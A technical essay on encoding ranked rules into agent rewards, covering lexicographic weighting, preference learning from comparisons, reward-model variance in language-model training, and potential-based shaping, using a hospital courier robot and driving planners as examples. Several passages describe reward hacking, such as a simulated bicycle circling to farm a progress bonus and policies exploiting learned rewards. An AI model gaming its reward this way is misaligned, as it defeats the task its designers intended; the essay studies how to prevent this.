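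Without the tie-breaker, a courier that always satisfies the collision rule but always blocks an exit scores 4.04. One that never blocks an exit but breaks the collision rule on a fraction q of its trips averages 4.04(1 − q) + 2.01, which is higher whenever q is below 49.7%. With ten rules and the same base, a courier that breaks the top rule on 98% of its trips and always keeps the other nine outscores one that keeps only the top rule. I would therefore not use a base of 2.01 for a robot that faces real uncertainty. A larger base lowers the threshold, which is 1/a for two rules, so limiting violations to one trip in a thousand takes a base of 1,000. With ten rules, that base would make the top rule worth 10³⁰ points.

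### Raising the multipliers during optimisation

Penlington and colleagues want the full lexicographic order, which Veer's reward was not designed to provide. Suppose two plans violate both rules, with robustness (−0.1, −0.9) and (−0.4, −0.1). The first plan is better on the more important rule. But neither plan earns any points, so the reward ranks them by average robustness, which is −0.5 for the first plan and −0.25 for the second, and the second plan ranks higher.

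Their alternative measures each violation rᵢ, which is zero when the plan satisfies the rule, and minimises

f = λ^N · r₁ + λ^(N−1) · r₂ + … + λ · r_N.

The multiplier λ starts small and grows during optimisation. While λ is small, the rules trade off against one another, and the objective changes gradually enough for the optimiser to follow. As λ grows, the important rules come to dominate.

For any single pair of plans, a large enough λ gives the right order. If one plan breaks only the lower rule, by 1, and another breaks only the top rule, by δ, their costs are λ and λ²δ, so the order is right once λ exceeds 1/δ. A violation of 0.01 needs a λ above 100, and one of 0.001 needs a λ above 1,000. No finite λ works for every δ, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's finding that weighted sums cannot reproduce lexicographic orders. Accordingly, Penlington and colleagues claim only that the formula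 represents the order in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

They also argue that the points where an optimiser can stop approach the best achievable plans, in which the most important broken rule is as far down the list as possible. This assumes that a violation's gradient is zero only where the plan satisfies the rule. The assumption can fail when a courier is squeezed between two people, because moving either way brings it closer to one of them, so the violation is at a local minimum even though the rule is still broken.

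One version of the algorithm solves the whole problem before each increase in λ. It takes more computation than the classical method of optimising the rules one after another, because there are more increases than rules. The other version raises λ after every optimiser step, which takes less computation.

Both versions handled a pedestrian who steps into the road and freezes. At 50 km/h, the car could not stop in time, so it swerved into the opposite lane and came back. At 18 km/h, it stopped. In a third scenario, the car had finished overtaking and was still in the lane for oncoming traffic. With Veer's reward, it drove straight on, because returning would have broken one more rule, the one about staying in the centre of a lane. With the growing multipliers, it returned to its own lane. Staying in the oncoming lane is a serious failure of the earlier reward, but the evidence is three scenarios,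 each planned only 1.5 seconds ahead in three steps. Penlington and colleagues give no planning times and warn that large multipliers may cause numerical instability.

In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2025) simulated an ambulance and two cars, each with three ranked goals, from 100 starting positions. One method weighted the goals 1, α and α², for values of α up to 50. Larger weights helped at first, but the improvement was not steady. In one scenario the ambulance, whose top priority was to reach its destination, ended up farther from it at α = 30 and α = 50 than with some smaller weights. Lee and colleagues attribute this to poor numerical conditioning, meaning that the cost is so much steeper in some directions than in others that the solver has difficulty finding a solution.

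Lee and colleagues' own method has no weights. It replaces each goal's optimisation problem with the equations that describe its solution, and uses them as constraints on the next lower goal. It did better on the top goals, but it failed to converge from 6 of the 100 starting positions, and the problem grows exponentially with the number of levels. They kept α fixed during each run, so they did not test whether raising it gradually avoids the trouble.

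Raising λ is also easier in planning than in reinforcement learning. A planner can discard its cost function after each plan, but a training run has to stop at some λ, which leaves the agent with an ordinary weighted sum. Raising λ is then a training schedule, and the final weights still have to suit the risks the agent will face and the rewards it could gain by breaking a higher-ranked rule.

### Planners published in 2026

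Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, keep the order and give up smoothness. They sort each rule's violations into numbered intervals and pack the numbers into a single integer, with the most important rule in the highest bits. In their example, collisions have one level of violation, lack of progress has six and leaving the lane has three, so

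cost = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane.

A trajectory with levels 0, 5 and 0 has a cost of 20, and one with levels 1, 4 and 0 has a cost of 48. A collision-free trajectory always has a lower cost than one with a collision, however badly it does on the other rules. The interval numbers give an exact order, but the cost changes in steps and has no useful gradient, so the planner samples many trajectories and concentrates on those with low cost.

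Intervals also deliberately change the order so that a negligible difference on the top rule doesn't outweigh a large one on a lower rule. In a strict lexicographic order, a trajectory with violations (3.005, 100) ranks above one with (3.006, 2) because of a difference of 0.001 on the top rule. If both top values fall in the same interval, the lower rule determines the order. Because every trajectory has fixed interval numbers, the preferences cannot form a cycle the way they did when the courier's designer compared risks in pairs with a tolerance. Two nearly equal violations can still fall on opposite sides of an interval's edge.

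Finer intervals follow the strict order more closely. Halder and colleagues confirmed this by raising the total number of intervals from 8 to 160 in 10,000 random eight-rule problems that were simple enough to solve exactly. At 20 intervals per rule, the packed cost needs 40 bits. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common in neural-network training hold only 24 significant bits, so a reward stored in them would lose the lowest-ranked rules.

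They also found that the usual robustness measure records only the worst moment of a violation, so a car that leaves its lane and returns gets the same value as one that drifts equally far and stays out. They add a term for how long the violation lasts, because without it a designer can rank the rules correctly and still get the trajectories wrong.

By contrast, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, put nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and add up the squared violations, with weights that differ by orders of magnitude between tiers. They call this a "priority bias" and acknowledge that a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of safety.

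Squaring makes small violations almost free. Suppose the courier would like to stop 1 metre inside the exit zone, and stopping v metres inside costs (1 − v)² in convenience. With a squared penalty w · v², the best stopping place is

v = 1/(1 + w),

so even a weight of 99 leaves a wheel 1 centimetre over the line. A plain penalty w · v puts the best stopping place exactly on the line once w reaches 2. This does not contradict the proof about continuous rewards, because only the best plan has to be right and not the whole ranking. The plain penalty has a kink at the boundary, however. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squares because their solver was markedly more reliable with them over some 28,000 solves.

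In 150 recorded traffic scenarios, the planner took a median of 28 milliseconds per plan and a maximum of 104. Its average compliance with sixteen safety and traffic rules differed from that of the recorded human drivers by only 0.04 percentage points. But compliance fell by 2.9 points on the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces and by 2.3 on speed limits, mostly in the scenarios where the planner departed furthest from the human's path.

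*Learning to Explain While Planning*, a 2026 paper on driving, also squares its violations, after passing them through a smooth function that is close to zero when a rule is satisfied. Squaring keeps the gradient that the sigmoid loses. On the paper's scale, a violation of 1 gets a penalty of about 1 and a violation of 2 gets about 4, whereas a sigmoid barely distinguishes them. But uncapped penalties can't preserve a ranking by themselves, because the penalty for a large violation of a minor rule can exceed the penalty for a small violation of a major one.

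A designer who controls the planner can keep the rules separate instead of adding them up. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives each rule its own measure of risk, such as the average violation in the worst few per cent of cases, and its own threshold, like the courier's threshold for collisions. If no policy meets a threshold, the algorithm searches for the policies that exceed it least.

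Smoothness is still necessary, but only within each rule. The algorithm divides the space of policies into boxes, measures the risk at each box's centre and uses a known limit on how fast risk can change to bound it across the rest of the box. If the risk at the centre is 0.02 and can change by at most 0.005 within the box, every policy inside has a risk between 0.015 and 0.025, so the whole box passes a threshold of 0.03. The algorithm can stop at any time and report how far from optimal its policy might be on each rule. Halving the sides of a box produces 2^d smaller boxes for a policy with d parameters, which is more than a million for 20 parameters, so the method suits a planner with a few adjustable numbers but not a neural network.

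## Learning the reward from comparisons

Every method so far starts from rules, rankings or penalties that a designer has written. Many people who could not write them can still watch two recordings of a courier's trip and choose the better one. Preference learning collects many of these comparisons and fits a reward to them, so that the preferred option in each pair tends to score higher. The comparisons can come from people, a program that applies a ranked list, or a language model.

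### The Bradley-Terry model and the hinge loss

The usual model dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability that someone prefers option A to option B a sigmoid of the difference in their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = R(A) − R(B).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P over all comparisons.

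The Bradley-Terry model treats an ordering as probable rather than binding. Suppose 100 nurses compare the courier's long route with its second route, and 88 prefer the long one. Their answers would contradict one another as strict constraints, but the model uses all 100 answers and fits a reward gap of about 2 between the routes. If only 60 had preferred the long route, the gap would be about 0.4.

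The gap therefore measures how much people agree, not how much worse one option is. Suppose 88% of the nurses consider hitting a patient worse than arriving late, and 88% consider arriving late worse than scraping a wall. The fitted scores are 0 for scraping a wall, −2 for arriving late and −4 for hitting a patient. An agent that maximises expected reward would then be indifferent between arriving late for certain and a coin toss that decides whether it scrapes a wall or hits a patient. The scores rank the three outcomes correctly, but hardly any of the nurses would accept that gamble.

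If everyone agrees, the model has no best fit. The loss for one comparison is log(1 + e^(−gap)), which keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero. Once a reward ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing until training stops. To limit them, designers usually add regularisation, a penalty on large scores or weights. With a penalty of 0.01 × gap², one answer produces a gap of about 2.8, and ten identical answers produce about 4.7. The size of the gap then depends on the penalty and on how often people answered the question, neither of which has any moral meaning.

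A hinge loss stops the growth in a different way. It is

max(0, m − gap),

where the margin m is the least difference in score that a comparison demands. The loss is the amount by which a pair misses its ordering constraint, and it is zero once the pair meets it.

| Gap | Bradley-Terry probability | Bradley-Terry loss | Hinge loss with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
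| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0 |

With the 100 nurses, the hinge loss sets the gap at exactly 2, and it would do the same if only 51 had preferred the long route. The gap depends on which option the majority prefers, not on the size of the majority. That suits a rule that should hold regardless of how many people agree with it, but it discards evidence that a question is contested.

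Neither loss guarantees that the reward ranks the preferred option higher in every pair. Both sum over all the comparisons, so training can get one pair wrong to improve the fit on many others, as the standard statistical fit did in the test by Nasipuri and colleagues.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, prove that if the total Bradley-Terry loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, every compared pair is in the right order. A designer can use this as a check. It holds because a single tied or reversed pair adds at least log 2 to the loss. A lower total guarantees larger reward gaps, and at a total of 0.01 every gap exceeds 4.6. The condition is strict because it applies to the total loss, so with 1,000 comparisons the average has to be below 0.0007. If two people give opposite answers to the same question, their answers add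 at least 1.39 to the loss, so the check can never succeed.

### Penalising jumps along the trajectory

A reward can fit every comparison and still jump about from step to step, which makes it harder to learn from. Brown and colleagues therefore add a smoothness term and minimise

−log P(all the orderings) + average of (rₜ − rₜ₊₁)²,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the average covers the steps of every full trajectory.

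Their method, LEOPARD, learns from demonstrations as well as comparisons. It ranks a good demonstration above everything the agent has done and a bad demonstration below it, which produces a partial order. For each option A, the model then gives the probability of choosing A from a set containing A and every option ranked below it:

P = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + the sum of e^R(B) for every B below A).

With only one option below A, this is the Bradley-Terry model. (The full formula also multiplies the scores by a number for how reliable each source of feedback is.)

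Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, with 16 runs of each. A program generated noisy answers from each task's true reward by sampling from the same sigmoid that the method assumes. The table gives the average true reward when half the feedback was comparisons and half was good demonstrations.

| Task | LEOPARD | Better of two existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (a running robot) | 5,650 | 1,540 |
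| Cliff Walking (a grid with a drop) | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 2,630 | 150 |

LEOPARD's lead is large, but the Cliff Walking figures leave out runs with extremely low rewards, including two of LEOPARD's 16. With demonstrations alone, one existing method averaged 849 on that task, compared with LEOPARD's 580.

With comparisons alone, LEOPARD averaged −252 on Cliff Walking. An agent loses 1 point on each of the 250 steps it spends away from the goal, so −252 is about what it would score if it avoided the cliff but never reached the goal.

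Brown and colleagues write that the smoothness term makes the reward easier to learn from and that it worked well in practice. But their main experiments compare methods that differ in several ways, so the results do not show how much of the lead comes from that term.

The smoothness term can also penalise harmless steps. Suppose the second route takes ten steps and the courier blocks the exit on one step in the middle. A reward of −5 on that step and 0 elsewhere gives the trip a total of −5, and so does a reward of −0.5 on every step. The squared changes between steps add up to 50 for the single penalty and 0 for the even one. If the reward model can recognise the corridor from the courier's position, the smoothness term favours the even penalty. The courier then learns to avoid the whole corridor, even on trips when it could pass through without blocking anything. To prevent this, people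 have to compare trips through the same corridor with and without the violation.

### From objectives to questions about weights

Before fitting a reward to comparisons, a designer has to decide what it should measure. Shi and Knox propose starting with a description of the task in ordinary language. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until the answers stop changing. For example, someone who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks ultimately wants to save time. The designer then picks a measurable quantity for each of these fundamental objectives. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Choosing a measure is already a moral decision, because either of these might barely register a courier brushing against a frail patient.

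This usually produces more measures than the reward needs. The second step arranges them in a graph of causes and effects and assigns a penalty for including each one. The reward covers a measure if it includes that measure or covers all of its direct causes. An algorithm finds the set with the lowest total penalty that covers everything the designer cares about. It treats the graph as a flow network and finds the minimum cut between the original causes and the outcomes that matter, which takes polynomial time.

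Suppose the courier's speed affects both its trip time and its collisions, and crowding affects only its collisions. Measuring speed costs 1, crowding 2, trip time 1 and collisions 5. Measuring trip time and collisions directly would cost 6. Speed and crowding account for both and cost only 3 to measure, so the algorithm selects them.

That saving could produce a bad reward. Speed is dangerous in a crowd and harmless in an empty corridor, and a weighted sum of speed and crowding cannot express the difference. If wet floors also cause collisions and the graph omits them, the reward won't account for those collisions. Shi and Knox assume that the designer can determine the causal relationships. For serious harms, a designer would do better to measure the harm itself.

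The third step finds the weights. The reward is a weighted sum w · x, where x lists the measures for a whole trip. If a person prefers trip A to trip B, then

w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0,

which excludes all the weights on one side of a plane. The method invents each new pair of trips so that this plane passes through the middle of the remaining region, and either answer removes a large part of it.

Suppose the courier's reward is its task value minus c for each collision, with c somewhere between 0 and 1,000. The first question might be whether one more unit of task value would justify 0.002 extra expected collisions. c is below 500 if the answer is yes and above 500 if it is no. Ten such questions narrow c to a range about 1 wide.

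With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. The logarithm appears because each answer removes at least a fixed fraction of the region. For five weights with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45, which must be multiplied by a constant that the bound doesn't specify. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 17 to n log₂ κ.

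The bound assumes that every answer is correct. Suppose the right value of c is 600, but the person answers the first question wrongly, so the method concludes that c is below 500. Every later answer is correct and pushes the estimate up, and the method finishes just under 500. No contradiction appears, because each question splits the remaining region and either answer leaves some weights in it. Shi and Knox present this consistency as an advantage. They also note that the method never asks the same question twice, though repeating a question is how a designer would catch a mistake.

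The method also returns a finite weight for someone who gives collisions absolute priority. That person will refuse every trade, and c will end up close to 1,000 only because the designer started with that limit. A designer who sees a weight very close to an early cut or a starting limit should therefore ask more questions there.

Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or in simulation. It is unclear how reliably anyone can answer a question about 0.002 collisions, although the method lets the designer round the numbers or make the trips more familiar.

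### Recovering priorities from choices

Other methods try to discover whether people have a ranked list of priorities in the first place. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn several rewards in order of importance, where a lower one counts only if the options are nearly tied on all the higher ones. For each reward, the probability that A is significantly better than B is

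1 / (1 + e^(−α(gap − ε))),

where α measures how consistent the choices are and ε is the smallest gap that matters. The same formula with A and B exchanged gives the probability that A is significantly worse, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. With α = 5 and ε = 1, a gap of 2 settles the matter with a probability of 0.99. A gap of 0.2 leaves a 98% chance of a tie, and the next reward then decides. Because these probabilities are smooth, gradient descent can learn the rewards, the thresholds and the priority order together.

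In a simulated cancer treatment, the first priority in the true preferences was to keep the white blood cell count above a threshold, and the second was to shrink the tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the method predicted 92.4% of new ones correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. The gain is modest, since the results varied by almost 3 points between repetitions and the simulated experts followed the same kind of model the method assumes.

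Hüyük and colleagues also applied the method to real data, about 2.45 million observations of which patient received a donated liver in the United States and which patients did not. They estimated each patient's need from survival without a transplant, and the benefit as the days of life a transplant would add. A single reward treated one day of need as worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. The ranked rewards put need first, so once two patients differed by more than about 65 days in need, no difference in benefit could reverse the choice.

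This fits actual practice, in which organs go first to the sickest patients and clinicians may then decline an offer, hoping for a more beneficial one. It describes how an institution behaves, so a designer who turned it into a reward would adopt that institution's priorities without judging them.

The learned rewards also cannot always be merged into one. Hüyük and colleagues give three options with values of (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) on two ranked rewards. Under their model, the first option is more likely to beat the second than to lose to it, and the same holds for the second against the third and the third against the first. Tolerances caused the same kind of cycle when the courier's designer compared risks in pairs. Hüyük and colleagues therefore trained a policy with an algorithm that handles ranked objectives separately.

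*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes HERON, which learns a single reward and asks the designer only to rank the available measurements by importance. A program compares pairs of trajectories on the most important measurement. If the two differ by more than that measurement's standard deviation in the data, the better one wins. Otherwise the program moves to the next measurement, and it discards pairs that tie on all of them. A neural network then learns the reward from the winners and losers with the Bradley-Terry loss.

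HERON was tested on traffic lights at four simulated junctions, using six measurements such as queue length and waiting time. Success was measured by a weighted sum of the six, taken from earlier research. HERON's policies scored higher on that sum than policies trained with weights that shrink steadily down the ranking, and even higher than policies trained on the sum itself. A perfect learner trained on the sum could not be outscored on it, so HERON's reward must have been easier to learn from. The result gives less evidence that the policies respected the ranking, because success was a weighted sum.

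HERON was also more robust when the cars' speed changed halfway through training. Its comparisons depend on which trajectory did better, not on the size of the numbers, so a change of scale does not change the priorities. Bukharin and colleagues report further gains in code generation and robot control.

For moral rules, the conversion loses some of what the designer specified. Comparing pairs with a tolerance can again produce cycles. If trips with a collision always lose to trips without one, the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine how large the collision penalty should be, so its size depends on the regularisation. Because the program compares single trajectories, the ranking also does not specify how much risk of a collision is acceptable.

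Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine several people's norms by learning a separate reward from each person's demonstrations and then learning how to weight those rewards. To learn the weights, their method asks someone to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing the pairs whose answers will be most informative. Unlike Shi and Knox, they keep a probability for every set of weights. If someone gives an answer that has a probability of only 0.12 under the right weights, those weights become less probable but are not excluded, and later answers can make them more probable again.

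In one test, an agent on a small grid must rescue six lost people and also spend time operating a fire extinguisher. The simulated judge ranks outcomes first by the number of people saved and only then by how the agent handles the fire.

| | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| Standard method, learning one reward from comparisons alone | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

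Both methods learned the first priority, but the standard method largely neglected the second. The comparison favours MORAL, which also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

Another test showed that demonstrations can limit the damage from bad comparisons. One demonstrator aimed to help people and the other to clean, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues trained an agent with a judge that always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because the weights on the two demonstrators' rewards cannot be negative and no positive mixture of those rewards gives a higher reward for breaking vases. They point out that this protection holds only if every demonstrator's reward leads to safe behaviour.

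Random errors were more damaging. When 10% of the answers were random, the agent's behaviour strayed much further from the intended priorities, though increasing that share did less additional harm. All the judges in these tests were programs.

In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn a reward for each named value, which they call its grounding, and a set of weights for each person. The grounding describes what a value such as safety means in the domain, and the weights describe how much the person cares about each value. This allows for two people who agree on what safety is but disagree about its importance. Learning only a reward for each demonstrator would not reveal which values that person holds.

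They apply this to simulated firefighting and to route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The route case is difficult because the values are correlated. If the safest road is usually the most comfortable too, someone who takes it every day has not revealed which of the two matters to them. The method also combines values as a linear weighted sum, so it cannot represent the kind of threshold that Hüyük and colleagues found in the liver data.

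### When the learned order fails on new options

A reward can order every compared pair correctly and still misrank the next option the agent finds. In the courier's first linear programme, penalising task value was enough to rank the three routes correctly. But if the agent then finds a slow route that is worth 3 and blocks an exit, a reward of −1 per unit of task value gives it −3, which ranks it above the long route, which breaks no rule but scores −5.

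When the reward is a weighted sum of known measures, each comparison can be written as a list of differences, the preferred option's score minus the other's on each measure. The answers so far settle that a new option A ranks above B exactly when the list for A minus B is a sum of non-negative multiples of the lists already judged. Otherwise, some weights fit all the answers and still rank B above A.

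| Comparison | Task value | Exits blocked | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long minus second (judged) | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Second minus fast (judged) | −2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Long minus fast (new) | −5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Long minus slow blocking route (new) | +2 | −1 | 0 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so the answers to those two determine its ranking. No such sum gives the fourth row, because both judged rows have a negative task value. To rank it, we could ask two simple questions that hold all else equal, one on whether more task value is better and the other on whether blocking an exit is worse. The fourth row is twice the first of these differences plus the second. Comparisons that vary one thing at a time do the most to extend the ranking to new options, even though they may seem too obvious to ask.

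A neural network allows no comparable test, because it can assign almost any reward to an unfamiliar state. Peschl and colleagues found that performance fell when they trained new agents on rewards learned from demonstrations, which they took as a sign that the rewards were tied to the states visited during the original training. In their experiments, the standard method also failed to learn to avoid vases when the judge's top priority was helping people or cleaning. They suspect this happened because trajectories with few broken vases rarely came up for comparison.

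Training makes the problem worse, because an agent that maximises a learned reward moves towards behaviour that the reward scores too highly. HERON, LEOPARD and MORAL can therefore alternate between training the agent and comparing its latest behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues recommend this especially when the first policy is poor, since its trajectories give a biased sample of what a better agent would do. But a real courier robot would have to hit someone before anyone could rank that trip below the others. Shi and Knox's invented trips avoid this, because people can judge a collision that has never happened, provided that the designer has thought to include collisions among the measures.

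## Making the reward easier to learn from without changing the order

A reward that ranks every option correctly can still be too hard to learn from. An agent's learning speed depends on how much the options' scores differ and at which step the reward arrives, and the ordering doesn't determine either. A designer can adjust the size and timing of rewards to help the agent, but some adjustments change the order.

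### Sparse rewards and sudden jumps

The 60-cell corridor that Sowerby and colleagues used shows why sparse rewards are hard to learn from. The agent starts at one end and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the other. Until it gets there by accident, all its actions look equally good. Even once it has learned the way, its actions differ little in value. With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485, from the start, and a wasted step lowers that by 5%, or about 0.0024.

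Now suppose the agent loses 1 for every step instead. A wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the trip, which lowers the return by 0.0485. The best policy is the same, but the gap at the start between the right action and the next best is 20 times as large. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, who found that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states when only the goal earns a reward, but only with the square of that number when each step carries a penalty.

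However, step penalties can change a moral ranking. Under one of the courier's earlier rewards, the long route scored 4 and the second route scored 3. If the long route takes 60 steps and the second takes 40, a penalty of 0.1 per step changes these scores to −2 and −1, so the courier now prefers the second route, which blocks the exit.

Jumps in the reward also make learning harder, because the expected reward is nearly flat far from a jump and its slope is noisy to estimate close to one. Suppose the courier chooses where to stop, misses by about 10 centimetres (one standard deviation), and loses 3 if it ends up in the exit zone. If it aims half a metre inside the zone, moving its aim by a centimetre changes the expected penalty by less than a millionth, which gives it almost no signal to learn from. If it aims at the line, the same centimetre changes the expected penalty by about 0.12, but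 the courier has to estimate that slope from trials. With the simplest policy-gradient method, half the trials at the line give an estimate of zero, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 1.5 times the true slope. A larger penalty makes the slope steeper but increases the noise in proportion.

Smoothing away the jump may seem the obvious remedy, but the smoothest reward of all is a constant, which teaches the agent nothing.

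### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in language models, where the options are written answers, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues also measure its reward variance, the variance of its scores across the answers the language model currently tends to give. Reward variance is low when the likely answers all score about the same.

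Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum is 10 times higher. The theorem applies to both the true reward and the one used in training, however accurate the training reward is. Low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues prove that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

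Two rewards for the courier show how this can happen. Both score the four options between −1 and 1 and rank them correctly. Suppose the untrained courier takes each of the three routes a third of the time and almost never rams anyone at full speed.

| | Ramming someone | Fast | Second | Long | Variance over the three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread reward | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 |
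| Squeezed reward | −1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.00007 |

The squeezed reward has 2,500 times less variance, so the theorem's minimum time is about 14 times longer. In a case this simple, the real slowdown is close to 50-fold, because the differences between the routes are 50 times smaller. A higher learning rate would compensate, but a single case of ramming would then change the policy 50 times as much.

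Strict priorities tend to leave the lower rules with a small share of the reward. With ten ranked rules and the multiplier of 2.01 from the rank-preserving reward, the lowest rule is worth about a thousandth of the total points. If the designer scales the total to a fixed range, an agent that already satisfies the upper rules gets very little signal about the lowest rule.

The designer may still want the squeezed reward, because the spacing of the scores also determines which risks are worth taking. The evenly spread reward favours trying for the long route over taking the second route for certain whenever the risk of ramming someone is below 25%, while the squeezed reward favours trying only when that risk is below 0.5%.

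A second theorem shows that accuracy does not guarantee fast learning. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the true reward as slowly as you like, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but with which training raises it quickly. The inaccurate model does this by scoring a single good answer far above the rest. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every answer, which no real language model has. A third theorem, under the same assumptions, shows that the best reward model for one policy can train another very slowly. A designer who changes the agent may therefore need to change the spacing of the scores too.

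In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A large published reward model stood in for the true preferences. They compared it with five rewards learned from comparisons, and with a copy of the true reward that kept its ranking but squeezed its scores together. Four of the seven rewards show the range:

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
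|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons of the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from comparisons of existing answers in a dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the answers much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. Across the six rewards other than the true one, the rise in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

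The advantage of a less accurate reward can be temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. In a test of publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training on it raised its scores the most, but the answers did not improve to match. For a moral reward, variance is therefore worth having only once the order is right. Variance also matters less when the agent does not learn by following gradients. If a program generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice, however close together the scores are.

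### Adding hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how a designer can add hints without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory of T steps, the new return is

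G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Because the differences between policies stay the same, this preserves their whole ranking from that start state, including how the agent weighs risks.

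An ordinary progress bonus lacks this protection. In slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. The same can happen to the courier. Suppose it starts at A, the next square is B, and the laboratory is one step beyond B. Delivery earns 3, and γ is 0.9. The progress bonus gives 1 for each step towards the laboratory and nothing for steps back. The potential is 1 at A, 2 at B and 0 at the laboratory, where the trip ends.

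| Reward | Deliver the sample | Go back and forth between A and B forever |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | 2.7 | 0 |
| With the progress bonus | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| With the potential | 1.7 | −1 |

With the progress bonus, the courier does better by never delivering. With the potential, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, but moving back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, so a round trip loses 0.19 after discounting. The totals for delivering and never delivering are both exactly 1 lower than with the delivery reward alone, so delivering is still better by 2.7.

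Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any change not of this form can produce worse policies in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The 2022 paper *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* characterises all the transformations that preserve the set of optimal policies. But a transformation that preserves only the optimal policies can reorder the rest, and training often ends with a policy that isn't optimal.

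The ideal potential is the best return available from each state, which is 2.7 at A and 3 at B. With this potential, the right action always earns 0 and a wrong one immediately earns less (−0.57 for stepping back from B), so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but rough estimates can also help. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of every action's value, so the agent has to unlearn a bad potential just as it would a bad initial estimate.

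Potential-based shaping also does not reduce the flatness that Razin and colleagues describe. It shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the exact gradient is unchanged. The action gaps stay the same too, because the potential lowers the value of every action in a given state equally. Shaping helps by giving feedback earlier, so an agent that learns from samples can find good behaviour sooner and tell which step was responsible. Sowerby and colleagues' linear programme can also widen the action gaps, but it guarantees only that the chosen policy remains the best. Those gaps are worth checking, because when they gave every cell of the corridor a reward but left the action gap near zero, the agent learned much more slowly than with their carefully designed reward.

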